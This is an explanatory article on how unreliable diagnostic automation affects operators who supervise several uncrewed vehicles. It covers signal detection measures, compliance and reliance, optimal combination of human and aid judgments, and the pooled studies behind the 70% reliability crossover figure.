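# How Unreliable Automation Affects Operators Who Supervise Several Vehicles

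## What an imperfect aid is and how its errors are counted

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody on board. Its operator is the person who supervises it from a distance and is responsible for the result. Drones have often needed more than one operator. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) lists a crew of two for each American Predator and Shadow. Military planners want to reverse that ratio, so that one operator supervises several vehicles.

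An operator cannot watch the gauges, camera images and maps of several vehicles at once, and so needs aids. These are automated functions that report something or recommend an action, and they make mistakes. An aid might warn that an engine is overheating, draw a box around a possible target on the camera image, or propose a route past an air defense site.

Some American war planning now depends on this arrangement. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose breaking up large, expensive units into many smaller ones, many of them uncrewed. People would set the tasks, and software would pick the units and work out a plan. Without automated control, they argue, commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage so many units. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for a program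 that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for vehicles of many kinds. The aim is for a single operator to direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Supervising, diagnosing and acting

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A computer runs the process, and the operator reads its feedback and gives it commands only now and then. Cummings and colleagues describe the control of one drone as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop out handles navigation (waypoints, timing, no-fly zones), and the one around that is the mission, where someone has to interpret what the sensors pick up and decide how to respond. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so an operator who has to fly by hand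 has little attention left for the mission.

Health monitoring, the check that every system on board is running normally, is another loop. Cummings and colleagues draw it as a dashed line because a busy operator attends to it only intermittently. With several vehicles, automation has to handle flying and routine navigation in all of them while the operator manages the mission. Watching every aircraft's gauges is then an obvious task to give an aid.

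*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) uses a common four-stage scheme in which automation can gather information, analyze it, select an action, or carry the action out. A diagnostic aid stops at the second stage. For example, it reports that the fuel pressure is abnormal and leaves the decision to the operator. An aid at the third stage recommends turning back, and one at the fourth turns the aircraft around.

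When an aid proposes or takes actions, the effect of its errors depends largely on what happens if the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, the aid waits for approval, so a bad plan does no harm until someone accepts it. Under management by exception, the aid goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the plan in time, so a bad plan does harm if the operator does nothing. But each approval under management by consent takes attention, and Cummings and colleagues point out that the approvals can overload an operator who has many vehicles.

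Errors are easiest to count in diagnostic aids, because both the aid's answer and the correct answer are yes or no. They are harder to count in route planning, because a proposed route can be slightly or much worse than the best one, and evaluators must first decide how much worse counts as an error.

### Four outcomes and one percentage

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, sorts a diagnostic aid's judgments into four outcomes. An alert is a hit if there is a problem and a false alarm if there isn't. When the aid gives no alert, the outcome is a miss if there is a problem and a correct rejection if there isn't.

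Suppose an aid judges 1,000 engine readings, 20 of which come from real faults. It flags 90% of those 20 and stays silent on 90% of the rest. That makes 18 hits, 2 misses, 98 false alarms and 882 correct rejections.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (how often the event occurs) | (hits + misses) / all events | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 18 / 20 = 90% |
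| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 98 / 980 = 10% |
| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) / all events | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are true) | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 18 / 116 ≈ 16% |
| Negative predictive value (share of silences that are true) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 882 / 884 ≈ 99.8% |

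The aid is 90% reliable, yet about five out of six of its alerts are false. Reliability is an average over alerts and silences, and this aid is silent on 884 of 1,000 occasions, so the silences largely determine the figure. The operator, however, has to deal with each alert. Over the same period, four such vehicles would produce 464 alerts, 392 of them false.

The cause is the base rate. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

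positive predictive value = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b)).

When b is small, even a modest F applies to so many harmless events that false alarms outnumber hits. Had 500 of the 1,000 readings been faulty, the same aid would have produced 450 hits and 50 false alarms, and 90% of its alerts would have been true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even when the sensor is good. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) wrote in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half of conflict alerts in air traffic control may also be false.

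Laboratory experiments usually make the event far more common than it is in service, since a participant who meets one failure in three hours yields almost no data. This can greatly change an alarm's predictive values. In a series of experiments that Schuler reviews, Manzey and colleagues kept one alarm's properties fixed and varied only the base rate. As the base rate rose, the positive predictive value rose from 0.10 to 0.90 and the negative predictive value fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

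### Threshold and sensitivity

Two properties of the aid determine its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The alert threshold is how much evidence is needed to trigger an alert, and the designer can set it almost at will. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the aid distinguishes real events from noise, whatever the threshold. It depends on the sensors, the algorithms and how far ahead the aid must predict. Wickens and Colcombe note that a cockpit display that predicts conflicts between aircraft well in advance is bound to be less sensitive than a last-minute collision alarm, because the flight paths are still uncertain.

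In the usual model the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for noise and one for real events, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing. The aid in the example has d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Holding that value fixed and moving only the threshold gives the first three rows below. The last row is an aid that someone has unplugged.

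| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 176 | 804 | 82% | 10% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 | 90% | 16% |
| High | 10 | 10 | 5 | 975 | 98.5% | 67% |
| Never alerts | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98% | none raised |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches one more fault but adds 78 false alarms. According to Wickens and Colcombe, designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Reliability, however, is highest at the setting that misses half of all faults, and the unplugged aid comes second. When the event is rare, high reliability can mean that the aid hardly ever gives an alarm, so a buyer who asked only for reliability would get a bad aid.

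Two aids with the same reliability percentage can also make opposite kinds of error. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed two such aids. Their participants steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures, which occurred on 40 of 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid raised an alert on all 40 failures and also on 32 of the 40 healthy trials. The miss-prone aid caught 8 failures, missed 32 and never raised a false alarm. Each was right on 48 of the 80 trials, which is 60% reliability. Operators could safely ignore the gauge while the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, but only 56% of its alerts were true. The miss-prone aid's alerts were always true, but the system was healthy on only 56% of the trials when that aid stayed silent.

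An aid's measured reliability also depends on what counts as an event. Dixon and colleagues divided the session into 30-second trials with at most one failure in each, so the number of events was clear. A continuous flight has no such units. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also tested aids that they described as 60% reliable, in a drone simulation with ten system failures. One aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. Four errors set against ten failures gives 60%, but this leaves out all the time when the gauges were normal and the aid was correctly silent. If 90 quiet stretches had also been counted as events, the same four errors would have made the aid 96% reliable. According to Schuler, an earlier study from the same laboratory used ten failures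 plus five errors of one kind and called the result 67%, which fits ten correct out of fifteen.

These ways of counting errors are adequate for comparing two aids within one experiment. But two aids reported as 60% reliable in different papers may be quite different machines. The same uncertainty applies to the crossover point of about 70% estimated from pooled studies, below which operators do worse with an aid than without one.

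### What the operator does with the aid

The simulation by Wickens and colleagues shows the operator's side well because its screen resembles one in real use, with a camera image, a navigation map, a message box and gauges for the aircraft's health. The student pilots flew to given coordinates, reported what they saw there, searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets along the way, and watched for system failures. An auditory alert helped some of them with the failures.

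The gauges are the raw data for that alert, meaning the information the operator can use to check the aid. Searching the camera image is a concurrent task, which the operator does at the same time without help from the aid. Nearly all the harm a bad aid can do arises because the operator must divide visual attention between the gauges and the camera image.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested that people respond to a warning system in two separate ways, compliance and reliance. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) developed this idea into a general framework for predicting how each kind of error affects behavior. Compliance is acting on an alert. When the alert sounds on the drone screen, the pilot stops searching for targets and turns to the gauges. Reliance is leaving the aided task alone while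 the aid is silent, so the pilot keeps searching the image and does not look at the gauges. The term dependence covers both.

Wickens and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure compliance and reliance. They measured compliance as the time between an alert and the first look at the gauges, and reliance as the share of looking time spent on the gauges rather than the camera image during quiet flight. Other researchers define compliance differently. Schuler, for example, counts cross-checking as a separate response and only counts people as complying if they act on the alert without checking. A pilot who hears an alert, reads the gauges and then responds would therefore count as complying quickly under the eye-tracking measure, but not as complying under Schuler's definition. Compliance rates can differ between experiments simply because one let participants look at the raw data or counted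 their looking differently.

Depending on an aid more than is warranted is usually called misuse, and neglecting one that would help is called disuse. Neither can be identified from the operator's behavior alone. In the 1,000-event example, ignoring an alert would be right five times out of six, but whether it was sensible depends on how much harm an unnoticed engine fault would do and how long it takes to check the gauges.

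Trust is an attitude toward the aid, which researchers usually measure by asking operators, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviors. Trust and behavior often go together, but not always. A pilot who thinks most alerts are false may still check each one because the check takes two seconds and the aircraft is expensive. Another who thinks highly of the aid may let an alert wait because a target is coming into view. In one of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, heavier concurrent work led participants to ignore alarms, though the alarm's sensitivity and threshold had not changed.

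Depending on a machine is different from trusting it, and the difference matters when someone offers behavior as evidence of trust. Clark and colleagues used their mosaic warfare games to test, among other hypotheses, whether commanders could come to trust a machine that planned for them. The players tended to accept the machine's plans without much question, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the simulated units being extremely simplified. The players depended on the planner, but this does not establish that they trusted it or would have kept accepting its plans after a few bad ones.

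## What theory predicts for an operator with an imperfect aid

An operator who is free to ignore an aid should never do worse with it than without it. If the alerts carry information, the operator can use it, and if they carry none, the operator can read the gauges as before. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents a mathematical model with the condition that operator and aid together are at least as sensitive as either one alone. By this argument, an aid that is right 65% of the time should help a little, because it is more accurate than a coin toss. Yet pooled studies put the point below which operators do worse with an aid than without one at about 70% reliability.

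### The best an operator and an aid can do together

Signal detection theory sets the upper limit. Suppose the operator reads the gauges and forms an impression x of how strongly they point to a fault, while the aid computes its own figure y. Both are noisy. In the bell-curve model, x averages +d′/2 when there is a fault and −d′/2 when there is none, with a standard deviation of 1, and y behaves the same way with the aid's d′. If the two sources of noise are independent, the best decision rests on a weighted sum in which each figure counts in proportion to the sensitivity behind it:

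S = (d′ operator × x) + (d′ aid × y).

The average of S with a fault and the average without one lie d′ operator² + d′ aid² apart. The variances of the two terms add up to the same quantity, so the standard deviation of S is its square root. Sensitivity is the distance divided by the standard deviation, which leaves

d′ combined = √(d′ operator² + d′ aid²).

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) credits this formula to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964. The formula has the same form as Pythagoras' theorem, so when either the operator or the aid is much less sensitive than the other, it adds little to their combined sensitivity.

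If faults are present half the time and neither the operator nor the aid is biased toward either answer, d′ can be converted directly to a percentage of correct answers. An operator who is right 75% of the time then has a d′ of 1.35. The table shows the accuracy that operator could reach with each of three aids.

| Aid's reliability | d′ aid | d′ combined | Best accuracy if the aid shares its evidence | Best accuracy if the aid only alerts or stays silent |
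|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 1.44 | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.71 | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.90 | 92.6% | 90.7% |

The last column is lower because a yes-or-no alert discards the strength of the aid's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar found that subtracting 0.3 × d′ operator × d′ aid under the square root closely approximates the loss. The figures here come from the exact formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment on aided decisions.

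An operator with a yes-or-no aid should shift the threshold for calling something a fault, accepting weaker signs on the gauges after an alert and requiring stronger ones during silence. An alert from the 70% aid multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the operator should overrule it only when the gauges give evidence against a fault stronger than 2.3 to 1. The correct distance between the two thresholds, expressed as a ratio of odds, depends only on the quality of the aid, not on the operator's skill or the consequences of errors.

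Meyer and Kuchar found that the gain over the better of the two working alone is largest when operator and aid are about equally good. An operator and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08. If it is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing.

These figures assume that the operator and the aid are both unbiased, that their errors are independent, that faults are as common as normal readings, and that using the aid takes no attention away from other tasks. The equal base rate matters least for the puzzle, because the formula for d′ still holds when faults are rare, although the percentages change. The problems come from the other assumptions, including the unstated one that the operator gives the aid exactly the right weight.

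### How an aid can do harm

An aid that is correct 60% of the time can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the accuracy of an operator who is correct 75% of the time. Almost any drawback of having the aid is enough to cancel that gain.

The most obvious drawback of an aid is that the operator may check the gauges less carefully because the aid is also monitoring them. With the 70% aid, the operator's own accuracy could fall from 75% to about 66% before the pair did worse than the operator used to do alone. With the 60% aid, it could fall only to about 73%, so skipping a few glances at the gauges would be enough to cancel the aid's benefit.

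Considering the aid's advice also takes time. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, work through a case in which the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user accepts half of the advice, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting a recommendation, the user has less time to solve the problem and gets only 40% right. Together they get 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% right, worse than either would do alone. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the figure rises to 66%, still below the 70% from always accepting the advice. The user and aid together do better than either alone only when the user is very good at spotting bad advice. For example, with an aid that is right 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad reaches 68%.

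That example leaves out what the operator might do with the attention an aid frees. Meyer and Kuchar point out that even an insensitive aid may be worth having if it makes monitoring easier. An operator may lose a little accuracy on engine faults but find many more targets in the camera image. Whether the aid appears harmful then depends on which task the experimenter scores.

An operator who gives the aid too much or too little weight performs worse, even with unlimited attention. The next table applies the same formulas to the 75% operator and varies only how reliable the operator believes a yes-or-no aid to be.

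| Operator treats the aid as | Accuracy with a 60% aid | Accuracy with a 70% aid | Accuracy with a 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliable (ignores it) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 60% reliable | 75.9% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| 70% reliable | 75.0% | 78.8% | 86.5% |
| 80% reliable | 71.8% | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| 90% reliable | 66.2% | 74.4% | 90.7% |
| 100% reliable (always obeys) | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

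An operator who mistakes a 60% reliable aid for a 70% one loses its benefit, and mistaking it for a 90% one lowers performance by almost nine points. A 70% aid leaves more room for error, because the operator must overrate it by nearly 20 points before doing worse than with no aid. With a 90% aid, the only danger is trusting it too little.

An aid helps less when its errors coincide with the operator's, as they tend to when the aid and the operator's gauge rely on the same faulty sensor. Once the correlation between the noise in the two sources reaches about 0.38, an aid that is right 60% of the time adds nothing to an operator who is right 75% of the time. Correlation alone cannot push performance below the unaided level, because the operator could still disregard the aid. But an operator who keeps weighting the aid as independent evidence counts the same information twice, and accuracy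 drops to about 74%. Meyer and Kuchar expect correlated information to be common in practice, which would make their own estimates of the benefit too high.

A crossover can therefore occur only if the aid takes some of the operator's attention or the operator weighs the aid badly. Errors shared by the operator and the aid make a crossover easier to reach, but they are not enough to cause one.

### Measured shortfalls from the benchmark

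Laboratory studies can isolate the weighting problem by giving people a single task. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 people in three experiments to judge whether speckled images had more blue or more orange pixels. On some trials, an aid gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

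Their hit and false-alarm rates correspond to about 84% correct without the aid and 90% with it. Copying the aid every time would have given 93%, and ideal use of both sources about 96%. Bartlett and McCarley compared the measured sensitivity with what several strategies would produce:

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus measured d′ |
|---|---|
| Combine the aid's graded evidence with one's own, ideally weighted | +1.00 |
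| Shift one's own threshold by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Let whichever of the two is more sensitive decide | +0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin at every disagreement | −0.27 |

The participants did worse than they would have by handing the decision to the better judge. Their performance came closest to that of the fourth strategy, but the pattern of their answers suggests they weren't following it. More likely, they shifted their thresholds in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which did not help. Awarding points for correct answers, which Bartlett and McCarley tried in the third, did not help either.

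Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar gap with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Students with the better cues reached a d′ of 2.39 in the last block, but would have reached 3.03 by obeying the cue without looking at the grid.

Later studies found similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people using an aid to judge whether two faces belonged to the same person performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The finding about hard tasks is worrying for drone operators, who are given aids because their task is hard.

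*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. Participants still used the 60% aid almost optimally, because the ideal strategy gives such an aid little weight and so did they. The fourth strategy in the table therefore fits weak aids poorly. An operator who is 75% accurate alone would drop to 66% by siding with a 60% aid in 60% of disagreements, and people who use a weak aid near-optimally do not lose that much.

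Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments complicates this, because participants in some of them kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. The findings are compatible if people adjust to an aid's reliability in the right direction but by too little. They would then give too much weight to a useless aid, too little to an excellent one, and about the right amount to one somewhere in between. In the dot task, that point seems to be near 60% reliability.

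If so, bad weighting better explains the disappointing results of good aids than the harm done by poor ones. The dot experiments that found near-optimal use of a weak aid left out the camera image, the message box and the other aircraft. Competition for attention is therefore the more plausible source of a crossover among operators of uncrewed vehicles, although those experiments cannot show this directly.

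### Meyer's model of compliance and reliance

The combination benchmark treats an aid's errors alike as long as its d′ stays the same. Meyer's model in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes them by what the operator is doing when each one occurs.

A rational operator's compliance with alerts should depend only on the aid's positive predictive value, because the negative predictive value applies only when the aid is silent. Reliance on the aid during silence should depend only on the negative predictive value, because the positive predictive value applies only to alerts.

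False alarms reduce the positive predictive value of alerts. In what researchers call the cry-wolf effect, the operator learns that most alerts are false and responds to them later or stops responding. Because only the alerts have lost value, the operator should still be able to search the camera image undisturbed while the aid is silent.

Misses reduce the aid's negative predictive value, so silence no longer guarantees a healthy engine and the operator has to keep glancing at the gauges. Those glances take time away from the camera image, so the concurrent task suffers even when no fault occurs. When the aid does sound, however, the operator has good reason to respond at once.

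Taken strictly, the model implies that false alarms affect only compliance (how operators respond to alerts) and misses affect only reliance (how they behave when the aid is silent). Dixon and colleagues note that Meyer hinted at this independence without stating it, and they derived two testable predictions from it. Compared with people using a perfect aid, those with a false-alarm-prone aid should perform the concurrent task equally well between alerts, and those with a miss-prone aid should respond to alerts equally fast. Experiments have since found that false alarms also damage reliance.

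Testing the prediction takes care because a change in either misses or false alarms alters both predictive values. In the engine example, 16% of the alerts were true. If the aid caught only 10 of the 20 faults instead of 18 and still raised 98 false alarms, only 9% would be true. An operator who then responded more slowly to alerts would be acting correctly under Meyer's analysis, even though the aid's false-alarm rate had not changed. Dixon and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each faulty aid only one kind of error, and Wiczorek and colleagues avoided it by varying one predictive value while holding the other at 0.90.

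The model also leaves open whether lowering the alert threshold helps or hurts the concurrent task. Wickens and Colcombe describe two opposing effects. A lower threshold causes fewer misses, so the operator can look away from the gauges with more confidence. It also causes more false alarms, which interrupt the concurrent task because operators tend to check them eventually, even if late. Which effect is larger depends on how long each interruption lasts and how often the operator would otherwise have looked at the gauges.

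### When to obey, check or ignore an alert

Compliance should depend on the predictive value, but this principle alone does not determine how high that value must be. The operator can also look at the raw data before deciding, an option the simple model leaves out. Which option is best depends on the losses each would involve.

Let p be the positive predictive value, K the loss from checking (mostly attention taken from the concurrent task), A the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the loss from ignoring a real fault. Assume a check always reveals the truth.

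| Response to an alert | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | p × M | p is below K/M |
| Check | K | p lies between K/M and 1 − K/A |
| Obey without checking | (1 − p) × A | p is above 1 − K/A |

If checking is too burdensome to be worthwhile at any value of p, the operator should obey the alert when p exceeds A/(A + M) and ignore it otherwise.

The engine aid has a p of 16%. Suppose that ignoring a real fault carries a loss of 100 units because it may destroy the aircraft, turning back needlessly a loss of 50, and checking the gauges a loss of 1. The operator should then ignore alerts if fewer than 1% are true, obey them without checking if more than 98% are, and check the gauges otherwise. The total loss from checking all 116 alerts is 116 units, compared with 1,800 for ignoring them all and 4,900 for obeying them all.

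If the operator is tracking a moving target, the penalty for looking at the gauges, K, rises to 20. The limits move to 20% and 60%, and the same alert now falls into the range where ignoring it is the best choice. Neither the aid nor the engine has changed, and ignoring the alert is not disuse here. Anything that makes attention scarcer, including additional vehicles, raises K.

The same reasoning applies when the aid is silent. Checking the gauges is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden fault, multiplied by M, exceeds K. At the middle threshold, a fault is present in 2 of 884 silences, so the average loss from trusting a silence is about 0.2 units, compared with 1 unit for checking, and the operator should leave the gauges alone. At the high threshold, a fault is present in 10 of 985 silences. The average loss from trusting a silence is then slightly more than 1 unit, so checking is barely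 worthwhile. An operator who followed the rule at this threshold would monitor the engine almost as if there were no aid.

Real operators don't know these costs or probabilities exactly, and a quick look at a gauge can mislead. Schuler worked out an optimal strategy for operators who can verify what an aid tells them and compared it with the behavior of 125 participants, who looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while keeping a cursor on target. Feedback after each trial moved their behavior toward the optimum. In the related studies, participants also gave up some accuracy in finding threats to attend more to the cursor, the kind of trade the rule recommends when attention is scarce. Schuler thinks the strategy still needs empirical validation.

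## Pooled studies and the 70 per cent figure

Wickens and Dixon published the 70% figure in 2007, in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. They pooled experiments comparing people working with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid, scored each comparison, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70. The crossing point depends heavily on which experiments are included and how the experimenters counted errors.

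### How Wickens and Dixon got the figure

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists four conditions that an experiment had to meet. Participants had to be able to see all the raw data, so that the aid gave them no information they could not find themselves. The experiment had to compare work without an aid to work with an aid that made mistakes. The publication had to give enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Participants also had to know that the aid was imperfect, either because they had met its errors in training or because the experimenters had told them.

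These conditions limit where the figure applies. An operator with no gauges to read might find an alert useful even if it is right only 60 per cent of the time. An operator who believes the aid is perfect could do worse with one that is right 90 per cent of the time than these participants would have.

Wickens and Dixon ended up with 35 comparisons, but sources differ on how many studies these came from. Their abstract and Schuler both give 20. Rein and colleagues give 16, although the nine studies they kept and the eight they name as dropped add up to 17. The figure of 20 may be a count of separate experiments, since one paper can report several. The regression used the comparisons, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

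Each comparison received a score from −2 to +2. A score of +1 meant that people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 that they did significantly worse, and 0 that the difference was not statistically significant. Scores of +2 and −2 were for the few experiments that tested several levels of reliability. For example, if people did worse with an aid that was 80% reliable than with none, and worse again with one that was 60% reliable, the 80% aid scored −1 and the 60% aid −2.

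More reliable aids had higher scores, and the fitted line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. According to Schuler, reliability accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores.

A score of 0 can mean that the aid made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For example, if an aid improves performance by half a standard deviation, the result is not significant with 15 people in each group and scores 0, but with 50 in each group it scores +1. Rein and colleagues objected to the scoring for this reason, and because the usual significance cutoff of p < 0.05 is arbitrary and gives different scores to results that are almost the same.

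The crossing is the point where the average score on a straight line is zero, and expected scores change gradually around it. An aid that is right 68% of the time therefore has nearly the same expected score as one that is right 72% of the time. The interval describes how precisely the data locate the crossing, so it does not mean that aids above 77% reliability will help or that aids below 63% will do harm.

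### The FAA's re-analysis

The FAA wanted to know how accurate a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft had to be to help controllers. Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions but dropped studies without a usable baseline and some that compared the baseline only with the average of several aids. They added three studies that Wickens and Dixon had not used, for a total of 12 studies and 34 comparisons.

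They also replaced the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between average performance with the aid and without it, divided by the standard deviation. Their fitted line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

Each increase of 10 percentage points in reliability is associated with an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 1.0 standard deviation from an aid that is 80% reliable and a loss of about 0.4 from one that is 60% reliable, and it crosses zero at 65%.

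To estimate the uncertainty in that crossing point, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from their 34 comparisons and refitted the line to each. The 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. The lower end is worse than a coin toss when yes and no are equally likely. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the method treated the 34 comparisons as independent, but they came from only 12 studies, and comparisons within a study tend to resemble each other.

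Reliability explained 24% of the variance in the effects. Two comparisons from one visual search study, with effects of about 6 standard deviations, strongly influenced the fitted line. Without them, reliability explained 13% of the variance and the crossing moved to 0.62.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the kinds of error an aid made were related to how much it helped. Neither the hit rate nor the share of alerts that were true predicted this. A high false-alarm rate seemed to do harm, but the relationship reversed when they removed four extreme comparisons. The pooled data therefore can't show whether false alarms do more damage than misses, and evidence on that has to come from single experiments.

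The most serious weakness is that only two of the 12 studies found people doing worse with an aid, and both came from Wickens and Dixon's own research group and used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies give no way to interpolate a crossover, the reliability at which an aid stops helping and starts to harm. A line fitted to the 24 comparisons from those ten studies reaches zero gain at a reliability of about 30%, but the least reliable aid among them was right 67% of the time. Without the two extreme search results, the line slopes downward, meaning that more reliable aids go with smaller gains.

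In the ten comparisons from the two remaining studies, the aids almost always hurt performance. A line fitted to these comparisons alone crosses zero at about 80%, the highest reliability tested. The FAA's 65% therefore averages these results with those from a group of experiments in which aids almost always helped, and neither group changes from harm to benefit at 65%.

Wickens and Dixon's original pool had little more evidence of harm. Rein and colleagues counted five of its 16 studies that showed any statistically significant harm from having an aid, and three of those five lacked a direct comparison with the baseline.

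### The same reliability in different settings

Rein and colleagues list the effect of each aid in their pool, along with the type of task and the people who did it. The table below gives a selection.

| Setting | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid (d) | Place of the measured task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 to +3.23 | Only task |
| Artificial visual search, students | 75% | +1.02 to +1.84 | Only task |
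| Baggage screening, volunteers | 78% | +0.61 to +2.46 | Only task |
| Detecting aircraft conflicts, student pilots | 83% | +0.13 to +1.06 | Only task |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 | Main task |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 75% | +0.49 | Main task |
| Helicopter flight, pilots | 70% | 0.00 to +0.97 | Secondary task |
| Drone simulation, pilots and students | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 | Secondary task |
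| Drone simulation, pilots and students | 80% | −0.33 to −0.02 | Secondary task |
| Joystick tracking with a gauge to watch, students | 60% | −2.37 to +0.37 | Secondary task |

People searching a display gained about three standard deviations from an aid that was right 67% of the time. In the drone simulation, an aid that was right 80% of the time did not improve performance. At 67% reliability, the effects range from 0.07 to 3.23. That range is wider than the difference the fitted line predicts between a 60% reliable aid and a perfect one.

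The task's role, shown in the last column, separates helpful aids from harmful ones better than reliability does. In all 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only task, people did better with the aid. In the three where it was the main task among several, they did better or there was no difference. Where the measured task was secondary, people did worse with the aid in nine of 12 comparisons.

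This fits the theoretical argument that a crossover occurs only when tasks compete for attention or people weight the aid's advice badly. Schuler reports that Wickens and Dixon found that people with poor aids protected their performance on the concurrent task. The loss would then fall on the task the aid was supposed to help with, as it did in the drone simulation. But nearly all the secondary-task comparisons come from the same two studies, so the pooled data can't be used to separate the effect of extra work from anything else peculiar to that laboratory's simulations.

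The reliability figures are not directly comparable. Rein and colleagues warn that some studies counted no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as many as 95% of all events. The drone simulation's reliability figure of 64% leaves them out. Its false-alarm-prone aid caught 94% of the failures, and 67% of its alerts were true. An aid for an artificial detection task in the same pool had a reliability of 95% but did worse on both measures. It caught 40% of the signals, and 40% of its alerts were true.

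If the quiet periods in the drone simulation were counted as correct rejections, its aids that harmed performance could be among the most reliable in the pooled data, and the upward trend would flatten or disappear.

### The operator's unaided skill

Rein and colleagues were wary of applying the 65% figure to air traffic controllers. Most participants in their pool were not experts in the task, so they had plenty of room to improve. Experienced controllers already perform well, and Rein and colleagues thought even an aid that was 80% or 90% reliable might make their performance worse.

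It is therefore natural to compare an aid's reliability with how well the operator does alone. Wickens and Colcombe define a highly reliable aid as one that is more reliable than the person without it. Under the signal detection formula for combining two sources, a 70% reliable aid that shares its evidence can at best raise an operator who is right 60% of the time to 72%, and one who is right 95% of the time to just under 96%. If the distraction of having the aid lowers each operator's accuracy by two percentage points, the weaker operator still gains ten points and the stronger one loses about one.

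*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

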